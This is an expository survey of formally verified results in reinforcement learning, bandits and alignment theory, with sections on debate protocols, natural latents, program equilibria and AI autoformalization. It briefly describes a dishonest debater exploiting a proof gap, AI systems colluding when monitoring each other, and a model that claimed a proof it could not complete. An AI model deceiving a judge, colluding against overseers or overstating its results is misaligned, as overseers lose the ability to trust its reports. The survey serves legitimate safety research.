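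Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, checked this argument in Rocq. They also checked the policy improvement theorem behind policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to actions that look better under those values. Their proofs rely on a general rule that a property holds for v* if it holds for some starting guess, is preserved by every update with T, and carries over to limits. This rule replaces many arguments that would otherwise need explicit error terms. Chevallier and Fleuriot covered value and policy iteration in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021).

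Both projects defined a policy's value as a sum of expected rewards, one for each time step. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) started from the textbook definition, which uses a probability distribution over infinite trajectories, and proved that the two definitions agree. They also corrected a mistake in a textbook proof about Gauss–Seidel value iteration.

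Their Isabelle development produces programs that can solve planning problems with millions of transitions. For speed, a user can run all but the last round in unverified floating-point code. This is safe because the last round can check the answer regardless of how it was computed. If Tv differs from v by at most δ in every state, then v is within δ/(1 − γ) of v*. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends this work to approximate methods.

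### Learning from noisy steps

An agent that doesn't know p has to learn from samples. The mathematics for this goes back to stochastic approximation, a method for estimating an unknown number x* through a long series of noisy corrections. In a running average, for example, each new observation y_n moves the estimate x_n by (y_n − x_n)/(n+1), and the estimate converges to the true mean.

Vajjha, Trager and colleagues (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, proved Dvoretzky's general convergence theorem of 1956 in Rocq. Each new estimate is a function T_n of all the earlier ones plus noise W_n. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and the expected values of W_n² must have a finite sum. Without the noise, each step must satisfy

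```
|T_n − x*|  ≤  max( a_n,  (1 + b_n) |x_n − x*| − c_n )
```

where a_n, b_n and c_n are nonnegative, a_n tends to 0, the b_n have a finite sum and the c_n have an infinite one. So a step either lands within a shrinking distance a_n of the target or moves c_n closer, apart from a small expansion. The estimates then converge to x* almost surely.

Many algorithms meet these conditions if the sum of their step sizes α_n is infinite and the sum of the squared step sizes is finite (the Robbins–Monro conditions). The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance, and the finite sum of squares limits the total noise. Vajjha and colleagues also proved a version in which a_n, b_n and c_n are random. They dropped Dvoretzky's requirement that these depend only on the past, because the formal proof never used it.

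The Rocq theorem covers a single real number, whereas a learning agent updates many estimates at once. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Mark Chevallier proved Dvoretzky's theorem in Isabelle and described a proof for Q-learning as very close, but Zhang disagrees. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the state and action that just occurred, so a proof must show that the step sizes for each state–action pair sum to infinity. This requires a probability space of trajectories, which the thesis did not construct.

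### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

Zhang's Lean project proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from one continuous stream of experience. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates q(s,a) of the best total discounted reward available after taking action a in state s. When action A in state S yields reward R and leads to state S′, it changes one entry:

```
q(S,A)  ←  q(S,A) + α_t [ R + γ max_b q(S′,b) − q(S,A) ]
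```

Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 3, and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so a step size of 0.1 moves the entry from 2 to 2.17.

Linear temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the values of states under a given policy. It describes each state by a feature vector x(s), approximates the state's value by x(s)·w, and adjusts the weights w:

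```
w  ←  w + α_t [ R + γ x(S′)·w − x(S)·w ] x(S)
```

Zhang proves that, almost surely, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values and the TD weights converge to the point where the average update is zero. Besides finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for generating the data, the theorems assume the following:

- The Markov chain that this policy produces is irreducible (it can get from anywhere to anywhere) and aperiodic (it has no fixed cycle). For Q-learning this applies to state–action pairs, so the policy has to keep trying every action.
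- The step size at time t is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.
- For TD learning, the features are linearly independent, and the reward is the policy's average reward in the current state, not a sampled one.

Zhang builds the probability space of trajectories by applying Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to an enlarged chain. For TD learning, each point of this chain is a pair (S, S′) of successive states, so every update depends only on the current weights and one such point. For Q-learning, each point also includes the two actions.

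Proofs in this area usually compare the algorithm with a differential equation, but Zhang avoided this method because Mathlib has very few results on differential equations and control theory. The method works because, as the step sizes shrink, the weights come closer to following a smooth curve whose direction is the average update. If every such curve leads to the same point, the algorithm converges to that point too.

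**The Robbins–Siegmund theorem.** Zhang uses a theorem that Robbins and Siegmund published in 1971. Its special case in the Lean project concerns nonnegative random quantities z_n, which here measure the squared distance from the target. If

```
E[ z_{n+1} | past ]  ≤  (1 − T_n) z_n + C T_n²
```

for positive numbers T_n that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, then z_n converges to 0 almost surely. A standard proof adds the remaining noise, C(T_n² + T_{n+1}² + …), to z_n. The sum never rises on average, so it converges by Doob's theorem, and z_n converges too. Adding the inequalities over all n shows that the sum of the T_n z_n has a finite expected value. As the T_n have an infinite sum, the limit of z_n can only be 0.

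For TD learning, z_n is half the squared length of the error in the weights. That choice does not work for Q-learning, where the average update is guaranteed to shrink only the largest error in the table. The largest error is not a smooth function, so Zhang replaces it with a p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the errors' p-th powers, which is close to the largest error when p is large. With 100 state–action pairs that occur equally often and γ = 0.9, the argument works only if p is above about 4,600. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so p can be this large as long as it is finite.

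**Turning dependent samples into martingale noise.** When the samples are independent, the noise (the difference between a sampled update and the average one) has mean zero given the past, so the theorem applies directly. Zhang proves this case too, for any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions. When the samples come from a single stream, the next state depends on the current one, so the noise is biased.

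The remedy is to divide time into blocks and look at the weights only at the start of each block. Let α be the step size at the start of a block and β the sum of the step sizes within it. The total change over the block is β times the average update, plus three errors:

1. The sampled updates differ from what one would expect given everything up to the start of the block. This error has mean zero by construction, so it is martingale noise.
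2. The expected updates differ from the long-run average because the chain starts the block in a particular state. The chain forgets its starting state exponentially fast, so this error is at most a constant times α.
3. The weights move during the block, which adds an error of about β².

The theorem allows errors of order β² without any condition on their mean, so the second error is harmless if α is at most a constant times β². This requirement is why the step sizes are restricted. A block with β = √α lasts about 1/√α steps, or about 250 at t = 1,000,000 if ν = 0.8. Each block adds β² = α to the sum of squares, or about α^(3/2) per step. Since α^(3/2) is about t^(−3ν/2), the sum is finite only if ν is above 2/3. A published proof also covers ν = 1, and Zhang expects that proof to be easy to formalize.

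The hardest part of the project was formalizing the expected update in the first error. On paper, a mathematician would immediately write it as a sum over the chain's possible states, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. Deriving this formula from Mathlib's abstract definition of conditional expectation took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

### Stochastic gradients and bandits

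Stochastic gradient descent replaces ∇f(x_k) with an estimate G from a few random examples. If the expected value of ‖G‖² is at most M², an argument like the one for gradient descent bounds the expected average gap over k steps by

```
‖x_0 − x*‖² / (2αk)  +  α M² / 2
```

The second term doesn't shrink with more steps, so developers have to lower the step size to reduce it. The argument also requires G to be right on average at x_k, which is random because it depends on the earlier samples. The usual assumption covers only non-random points, and published proofs often apply it to x_k without comment.

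*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes an AI system that had to fill this gap for stochastic mirror descent, which includes stochastic gradient descent as a special case. The required lemma can be proved only if the Lean definition of the algorithm specifies how x_k depends on past samples and how the next sample is drawn. The system has formalized 33 algorithms without using `sorry`, including AMSGrad, a variant of the optimizer Adam, and several methods for nonconvex problems. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate 2026 Lean proof by Ben Cassie for stochastic gradient descent with bounded noise.

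One of the 33 is sharpness-aware minimization, a way of training neural networks that favours parameters whose loss stays low under small changes. Its published generalization theorem assumes that adding a certain amount of random noise to the parameters doesn't lower the expected loss. The proof uses this assumption for a smaller amount of noise, where it can fail. In a counterexample by Wang and colleagues, the loss is 0.4 without noise, 0.473 with the larger amount and 0.382 with the smaller. Their corrected theorem makes the assumption for the smaller amount.

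Formal results also exist for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Regret here is measured against always choosing the best action. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. At time t, the bonus for an action tried n times is proportional to sqrt(log t / n). As long as each action's observed average is within its bonus of its true average, UCB picks an action whose true average is Δ below the best only while that action's bonus is at least Δ/2. It therefore tries that action O((log t)/Δ²) times, and regret grows only logarithmically.

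*Bandit algorithms in Lean* (Degenne and Rauber) proves regret bounds for UCB and for a simpler algorithm that explores first and then commits to one action. Its framework allows each choice to depend on everything that happened before. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies UCB in Isabelle.

Some recent papers include Lean proofs of their own regret bounds, with varying coverage. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (2026) presents a new algorithm with a Lean formalization by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) uses Lean to check the regret bounds for online gradient descent and for Hedge, a method of weighting several predictors, but proves its probabilistic statements only on paper. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity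 Contextual Bandits* (2026), a materials-science paper, reports 57 Lean theorems with no `sorry`, including a regret bound for bandits with linear rewards, but its code declares 12 standard facts about matrices as axioms.

### How this compares with training a language model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning mostly use policy gradients. For a fixed question, let p(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward. The gradient of the expected reward J is

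```
∇J(θ)  =  Σ p(y) r(y) ∇ log p(y)
```

Developers estimate this sum from answers that the current model produces, update θ, and sample again. The policy that generates the data changes with every update, which violates a central assumption of Zhang's theorems. Degenne and Rauber's framework allows the learner's behaviour to change, but their UCB theorem covers a short list of separate actions, not a network whose parameters affect every answer.

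A language model satisfies the finiteness assumption, but it has too many states for the Q-learning theorem to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. A table would need entries for each of them, and training would have to visit every entry infinitely often. Almost sure convergence also doesn't bound the error after the finite number of steps that real training takes.

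The theorems for nonconvex problems fit neural networks better, but they typically guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen even when the policy is very bad. Suppose there are two answers with rewards 1 and 0, and the model gives the good one with probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the logistic function. Then the expected reward is J = p, and its gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 0.001 the gradient is also about 0.001, although the policy is almost as bad as possible.

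None of these projects reports a convergence theorem for policy gradients, though proofs exist on paper for policies with separate parameters for each state and action. Paper proofs also exist for Q-learning with a changing policy and for SARSA, a related method that learns about the policy it is following. In all of these, the Markov chain and the estimates influence each other, which Zhang's Lean framework doesn't yet allow.

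Zhang thinks convergence rates for Q-learning and TD learning should be easier to add. Proving them would use a version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem with explicit rates, which *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) proves on paper. No comparable convergence theorem for large neural networks is available to formalize. Convergence proofs for estimates stored in a table rely on changing one estimate without affecting the others, but an update to a network can change its behaviour on every question.

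## Which theorems from alignment research have been machine-checked?

The theorems in the last three sections come from probability, statistics and optimization. Alignment researchers have also proved some of their own, and people have checked a few of these in Lean. The two most substantial are about debate between AI systems and the conditions under which two minds share a concept.

### Debate when the judge can check only one step

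Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked how little human judgement a debate between two AI systems needs when the reasoning behind the answer is very long. One of their examples is a model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but an expert can't read a whole contract for every training example.

The reasoning is represented as a procedure of T steps that ends in "yes" or "no". Some steps are mechanical, and others require human judgement. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, one step is to judge whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. Complexity theorists call such a procedure an oracle machine and the source of the judgements the oracle. The debaters, A and B, can predict what people would answer, but the verifier, which applies the rules of the debate,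 has to ask real people.

Suppose first that every question has one definite answer. A argues for "yes" and B for "no":

1. A writes out the result of every step, ending in "yes".
2. B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a person.

If the right answer is "yes", A can write a correct record, and B has no wrong step to point to. If the right answer is "no", any record that ends in "yes" contains a wrong step, and B can find it by carrying out the procedure itself. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than the procedure requires and the verifier does far less. Only the dishonest side has unlimited computation, whereas in earlier theorems about debate both sides had it, so the honest side might have needed an infeasible search to win.

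This version uses cross-examination. The debaters and the verifier can question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other, and the verifier can read selected parts of the record. A developer can get such a copy of a language model by removing the earlier messages from its input. Without cross-examination, A can describe the procedure's full memory at the halfway point, and B says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half. A million steps take about 20 rounds, but the verifier has to read a full memory description in each one.

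### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the main theorem lets each question have a probability of "yes", such as the fraction of raters who would say that a study is flawed. The procedure's final answer is also random, and it must be "yes" with probability above 2/3 when "yes" is right and below 1/3 when "no" is right.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long procedure. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) compare the average of many yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which is 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 1,000 people are all certain to answer "no". If each instead has a 0.1% chance of answering "yes", the expected average rises by only 0.001, but the probability of an odd number of "yes" answers rises from 0 to 43%.

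The theorem excludes such fragile procedures with a Lipschitz condition. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

```
| P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′) |
        ≤  K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)
```

K can depend on how much people agree. One example is a procedure that asks the same question many times and returns the majority answer. If 90% of people would say "yes", K is about 2.5 no matter how many times the procedure asks. If opinion is evenly split, K grows like the square root of the number of votes.

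For a K-Lipschitz procedure with T steps and questions of length l, the theorem gives a protocol with these costs, up to constant factors:

| Resource | Cost |
|---|---|
| Time for each honest debater | K² T log T |
| Time for the verifier | K² + l log T |
| Questions to people | K² |

The protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. If "yes" is right, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 against any opponent, and if "no" is right, any A beats an honest B with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these probabilities. An honest debater who wins 60% of the time wins the majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

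At each step, A states the probability p that the next result is 1, given the results so far. The two sides then draw the result at random with that probability. To do this, A asks a copy of B for a random number between 0 and 1, B asks a copy of A for another, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and neither side can steer it. Without the random draw, A could choose a convenient result every time, even if each one was plausible on its own.

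B can end the debate by challenging any step. The verifier then asks people that step's question many times, and B wins if the fraction of "yes" answers differs from p by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up. If B never challenges a step, A wins when the last result is "yes".

**Why an honest A wins.** A samples its own predictions of human answers until its estimates are probably within 1/(8d) of the truth at every step. If B challenges, the verifier's sample is also within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability at least 98%, so the two estimates are close enough for A to win. If B doesn't challenge, the debate simulates the procedure with slightly wrong probabilities. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most K/d, or 1/150. That chance was originally at least 2/3, so it is still above 3/5 after subtracting all the errors.

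An honest B challenges whenever A's number differs from its own estimate by 1/(2d) or more. B almost always catches an error of 3/(4d) or more, and the verifier then almost always agrees. B may miss smaller errors, but these should again change the final probability by at most 1/150. A therefore wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The number of questions doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but with K = 1, the published protocol has the verifier ask about 20 million questions for one challenged step. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead of the paper's bound reduces this to about 3.3 million.

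### A gap in the published proof

The last part of the argument for B fails when a procedure repeats a question. The proof replaces A's reported probabilities with a single oracle O′ and applies the Lipschitz condition to it. But an oracle assigns each question one fixed probability, whereas A can report different probabilities for the same question at different steps.

Consider a procedure that asks an evenly split question 40 million times, in four batches of 10 million, and says "yes" if the first batch has the most "yes" answers. If the probability of a "yes" answer is the same throughout, each batch is equally likely to have the most, so the procedure says "yes" at most a quarter of the time. The right answer is therefore "no", and K = 1 satisfies the Lipschitz condition. If A reports 50.08% throughout the first batch and 50% in the others, a challenge would fail because the verifier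 tolerates differences of up to 0.17 percentage points. Without a challenge, the first batch has the most "yes" answers more than 99.9% of the time, and A wins with the wrong answer.

Letting O′ depend on the whole record so far, not just on the question, fixes this. The Lipschitz condition then covers A's trick, and K for this procedure is in the thousands. The theorem still holds, but for fewer procedures than the paper's definition suggests.

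### Irving's formalization

Geoffrey Irving published a Lean proof of the main theorem together with the paper. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and formalizing it a fun exercise, and said his main purpose was to learn Lean 4. The proof is still an early case of alignment researchers machine-checking their own theorem.

The Lean version seems to avoid the gap. In Irving's code, A, B and the verifier all receive the entire record at every step, and A gives a probability for the next result given that record. If the oracle's questions also contain the whole record, no question occurs twice.

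Two design choices made the proof easier. Irving defined probability distributions with only finitely many possible outcomes, so every expected value is a finite sum and the proof doesn't have to show that an integral exists. Irving also defined a type of computation that can query an oracle but can't inspect it. Because a query is the only way to get an answer from the oracle, Lean can count each player's queries.

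The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, lists how the checked result differs from the paper's:

- It proves the completeness and soundness of the protocol, but the only cost it counts is the number of oracle queries. It therefore doesn't check the time the verifier spends reading, or the time either debater spends on anything except queries.
- It doesn't cover the amount of memory the players use.
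- Its Lipschitz condition applies to one input at a time, whereas the paper requires the same K for all inputs. This makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger, because a procedure may be fragile on some other input.

The Lean protocol also draws each result from a trusted source of randomness, so the proof doesn't cover the exchange of random numbers between copies. The constants in Lean differ from those in the paper too, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt.

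Some of the theorem's assumptions matter more in practice than these omissions. It assumes that people can judge each step correctly on average, and that someone can write out the whole argument in such steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions.

Irving hoped the code would support follow-up results. Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, drops the requirement that the debaters write out the whole argument. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need only one prover. Neither appears to have a machine-checked proof.

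### Natural latents

A person and an AI system could make the same predictions about the world using entirely different concepts. If so, people might be unable to express what they want in terms that the system uses. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell study when translation between the two sets of concepts is guaranteed. They consider two agents who agree on the joint distribution of two observable quantities, X and Y. Each agent explains the connection between X and Y with a latent variable, meaning one it doesn't observe directly.

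Their theory uses two conditions on a latent variable V:

- **Mediation:** once V is known, X and Y are independent, so V accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X alone is enough to determine V, and so is Y alone.

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, let X and Y be the detailed states of two distant regions. Either region is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and once the temperature is known, one region reveals almost nothing more about the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

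Suppose one agent, Alice, uses a natural latent V, and another, Bob, uses any variable M that satisfies mediation. Then M determines V. The proof is short in the exact case. X and Y are independent given M, and Alice can calculate V from either one alone. V must therefore be independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines V.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X as the latent variable, since X and Y are trivially independent once X is known. So if V is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X and, by the same argument, of Y.

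### The stochastic and deterministic versions

A weaker form of redundancy is easier to test for in data. It requires only that once either X or Y is known, the other adds no information about V. Variables that satisfy mediation and this weaker condition are called stochastic natural latents, and those that satisfy mediation and the original redundancy condition are called deterministic natural latents.

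An example from the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's work shows the difference. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goosebumps at exactly the same temperatures. The exact temperature is a stochastic natural latent, because it determines both the state of the mirror (X) and the state of the skin (Y), and someone who has seen the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin. It isn't a deterministic natural latent, because nobody can tell the exact temperature from the mirror. The yes-or-no variable "the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up" is a deterministic natural latent.

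If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, an exact deterministic one also exists. The possible values of X and Y then fall into separate blocks, X and Y are independent within each block, and the block's label is the deterministic latent.

Real cases are approximate, so the theory measures errors in bits. H(W|X) is the entropy of W given X, or how uncertain W remains once X is known. I(X;Y|V) is the conditional mutual information, or how much X still reveals about Y once V is known. The total errors are

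```
stochastic error of V     =  I(X;Y|V) + I(V;Y|X) + I(V;X|Y)
deterministic error of W  =  I(X;Y|W) + H(W|X) + H(W|Y)
```

The conjecture is that a small stochastic error guarantees a small deterministic error for some other variable. In the form that people eventually proved, there is one constant C such that, for any X and Y with finitely many values and any V, some function W of X and Y satisfies

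```
deterministic error of W  ≤  C · (stochastic error of V)
```

For example, let X and Y be fair yes-or-no signals that agree 89% of the time. Suppose a hidden fair signal V causes both, and each matches V 94.2% of the time, independently of the other. Mediation then holds exactly, and the other two terms are 0.179 bits each, so the stochastic error is 0.358 bits. The smallest deterministic error of any function of X and Y is 0.5 bits, which W = X achieves, so C must be at least 1.4.

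### From a flawed proof to a checked one

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof or disproof. About four months later they announced a proof of their own, with a constant of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It had three steps:

1. Replace V with a new variable drawn at random from the distribution of V given one of the two observables, say Y. The new variable satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. An earlier theorem of theirs, called "resampling conserves redundancy", was supposed to show that the other errors stay small.
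2. Among all variables that do at least as well on every condition, pick one that can't improve on any condition without getting worse on another.
3. Show that if two values of this variable are both compatible with the same value of Y, they give the same predictions about X. Merging all such values leaves a variable that is a function of Y.

Wentworth and Lorell expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on this result, and rewrote their introductory paper around deterministic latents. In mid-October 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed them that the resampling theorem in the first step of the proof was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell then added a notice to *Natural Latents* saying that the proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's translation theorem didn't depend on the flawed proof, but they could no longer be sure that working only with deterministic latents loses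 no generality.

Numerical tests had not revealed the problem. The announcement even cited some empirical evidence that the resampling bounds could be made tighter.

A likely reason for the failure is that the theorem measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the first of the two distributions it compares. An outcome that is rare under the original distribution therefore adds little to the original error, but it can add a lot to the new error if resampling makes it common.

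Lorell repaired the resampling step for a different measure on 31 October 2025, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, so neither can hide an outcome that is common under the other. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof uses repeatedly. If V has errors e₁ and e₂ on the redundancy conditions and e₀ on mediation, resampling from X gives errors of at most

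```
0,      (2√e₁ + √e₂)²,      (2√e₁ + √e₀)²
```

If all three original errors are 0.01, the new ones are at most 0, 0.09 and 0.09. This replaced only the first step of the failed proof and used a different measure, so the conjecture remained open.

About a year after the first announcement, a note was added to Wentworth and Lorell's post saying that there was a new proof. Lorell had spent roughly a month trying different ways of using AI models on the problem, with Lean checking their work. The proof establishes the conjecture with C = 1771. Lorell published it only as Lean code and had not studied its argument closely.

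Another researcher had used Claude Fable on the same problem for about two weeks. The model claimed a similar result, but when the researcher asked for a formal proof, the model found and fixed dozens of flaws and never finished the proof. Until Lean accepts a proof, even someone who works with the model every day may not be able to tell whether an argument is nearly complete or will never work.

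There is good evidence that the checked statement is the intended one. Before Lorell's announcement, someone else had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand, and a little extra code derives that statement from Lorell's theorem. The same person also ran the result through comparator, a tool that guards against proofs written to deceive Lean's ordinary checks.

### Lowering the constant

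A constant of 1771 makes the theorem weak in practice. A variable W that never changes has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that X and Y share. If they share 10 bits, this W has an error of 10 bits. The theorem guarantees a smaller error only if the stochastic error is below 10/1771, or about 0.006 bits.

Other people soon lowered the constant, largely with AI models. According to comments on the announcement, it fell to 698 and later to 96. With C = 96, the theorem is informative in the same example for stochastic errors below about 0.1 bits. When the first improvement appeared, Lean had checked the new number in a supporting theorem, but the project's main theorems still used 1771. The `#print axioms` command showed only Lean's three standard axioms.

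Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the best possible constant is about 2, and a contributor has published a Lean project giving a lower bound of 1.948. Lorell wants a proof with a nearly optimal constant partly because a proof with a large constant probably relies on steps that don't explain why the theorem is true.

The theorem limits only the total error. It can't be strengthened in the natural way, by requiring W to mediate at least as well as V and to have a redundancy error at most a constant times that of V. For a counterexample, take two fair signals X and Y that usually agree, and let V reveal X with probability 1% and reveal nothing otherwise. V is a poor mediator, but its redundancy error is tiny. A constant W mediates slightly worse than V, so it fails the requirement. Every non-constant function of X and Y has at least 100 times the redundancy error of V, and lowering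 the 1% probability can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

A contributor working mainly with GPT-5.6 has extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. At first the proof covered only a weaker kind of natural latent, one that can be recovered from the remaining observables whichever one is left out. The contributor had meant to cover latents that can be recovered from each observable alone, and noticed the difference only after announcing the result. The project now covers both kinds and everything in between.

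### Programs that prove things about each other

Debate works only if the two systems compete. If they collude, the human judge no longer has an opponent looking for mistakes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code.

The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

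Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a suitable proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. A proof of P would make DupocBot cooperate, so the condition holds and P is provable. This argument ignores the limit on proof length, but Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the copies also cooperate when k is finite and large enough. Neither player can then gain by switching to another program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

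Duclaux and colleagues specify the proof system exactly and formalize the theory in Lean, which they believe is the first such formalization for programs with limited proof searches. They also settle an open question about what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Some outcomes depend on unsolved questions about how long certain proofs must be, and this dependence is explicit in the Lean theorem.

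Duclaux and colleagues' most practical finding comes from experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than from a theorem. Programs that received more information about their opponents cooperated more. From this, the researchers conclude that developers who have AI systems check each other should control what the systems can learn about one another. The experiments used simple programs, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

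The older version of this theory, which has no limit on proof length, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). That work began at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ModalAgents, a 2026 Lean project by Berns, formalizes the programs in the paper. Foundation, a Lean library for mathematical logic, also includes the logic behind Löb's theorem.

### Game theory, and results nobody seems to have checked

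Other parts of game theory are useful for alignment because debate training is a game between two models. In a forum comment, lunatic at large described game theory as almost completely absent from Mathlib, with only scattered attempts elsewhere. A separate library, *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, now has many of the standard results. It includes proofs that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, possibly with randomized strategies, and that both sides have optimal strategies in a finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss (the minimax theorem). It also includes Aumann's theorem that agents who start from the same probabilities can't knowingly disagree.

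These theorems establish that an equilibrium exists, but not that training finds it. The library excludes continuous strategy spaces, such as the parameters of a neural network, and algorithms for computing equilibria. Its entry for Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns combining many people's preferences into one ranking, proves only the easy direction, that a dictatorship satisfies two of Arrow's conditions. The entry does not prove that only a dictatorship can satisfy them.

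Some results on the edge of alignment research also have formal proofs. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which derives expected-utility maximization from axioms about preferences. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the paper on self-improving coding agents, includes Lean proofs of a bound on training error and of results about a game in which an agent accepts only changes that improve its score. It also gives examples showing that some theorems' hypotheses can be satisfied, since a theorem with contradictory hypotheses would be true but useless.

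No machine-checked theorem appears to be specifically about reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. None of the projects above covers logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

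## How well do AI systems turn papers into checked proofs, and what does it cost?

An AI model wrote the formal proof of the natural latents conjecture, and by late 2026 this was no longer unusual. A September post on Computational Complexity (2026), a theoretical computer science blog, notes that people no longer need to write Lean code by hand, or Python. In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal development. It must translate definitions and statements as well as proofs, and a single paper can contain dozens that must fit together.

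### From a paper to a Lean project

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Lean*, describe a system that starts from a paper's PDF. It consists of agents, which are AI models that can edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean. One of the test papers introduced FISTA, a 2009 method that extends Nesterov's acceleration to functions with kinks. The system works in four stages:

1. An agent lists the paper's definitions, algorithms and theorems, and records which depend on which. FISTA's convergence theorem depends on the algorithm, for example, and the algorithm depends on the definition of the optimization problem. The agent also adds definitions that the paper uses but never states.
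2. Other agents translate each definition and statement into Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A checking agent compares the result with the source and sends mismatches back for repair.
3. Agents prove the statements in order of dependency. A planner splits each proof into smaller lemmas and a prover writes the Lean code. If Lean rejects the code, the errors go into the next plan. Results that don't depend on each other can proceed in parallel.
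4. Agents shorten the proofs, build the whole project together, and move definitions that several papers share into a common library.

By November 2026, Bai and colleagues had run the system on 20 optimization papers totaling 411 pages, including Nesterov's original five-page paper from 1983. Every project compiled without `sorry`. Four experts compared the 494 formalized items with the papers and judged that 473 (95.7%) kept the source's meaning. They repaired the other 21 by hand. The system used a supporting library drawn partly from a textbook on convex analysis and partly from Optlib.

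Most of the computation goes into proofs. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. In a test on three of the papers, GPT-5.6-Terra used 22% of its tokens on statements and 78% on proofs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also proved all 81 items in those papers, but used 3.4 times as many tokens on the proofs.

### Thirty thousand agents and one textbook

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 formalized a graduate algebraic combinatorics textbook of more than 500 pages. In one week the agents produced 130,000 lines of Lean, covering all 340 target theorems and definitions.

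The researchers organized the agents like a software team. Sketchers translated each chapter's definitions and statements, and provers filled in the proofs. One reviewer checked every proposed change for agreement with the textbook, and another checked the quality of the code. A change entered the shared code only if both reviewers approved it and the project still compiled. Agents that got stuck described the problem in a shared folder, and maintainers took their tasks from it.

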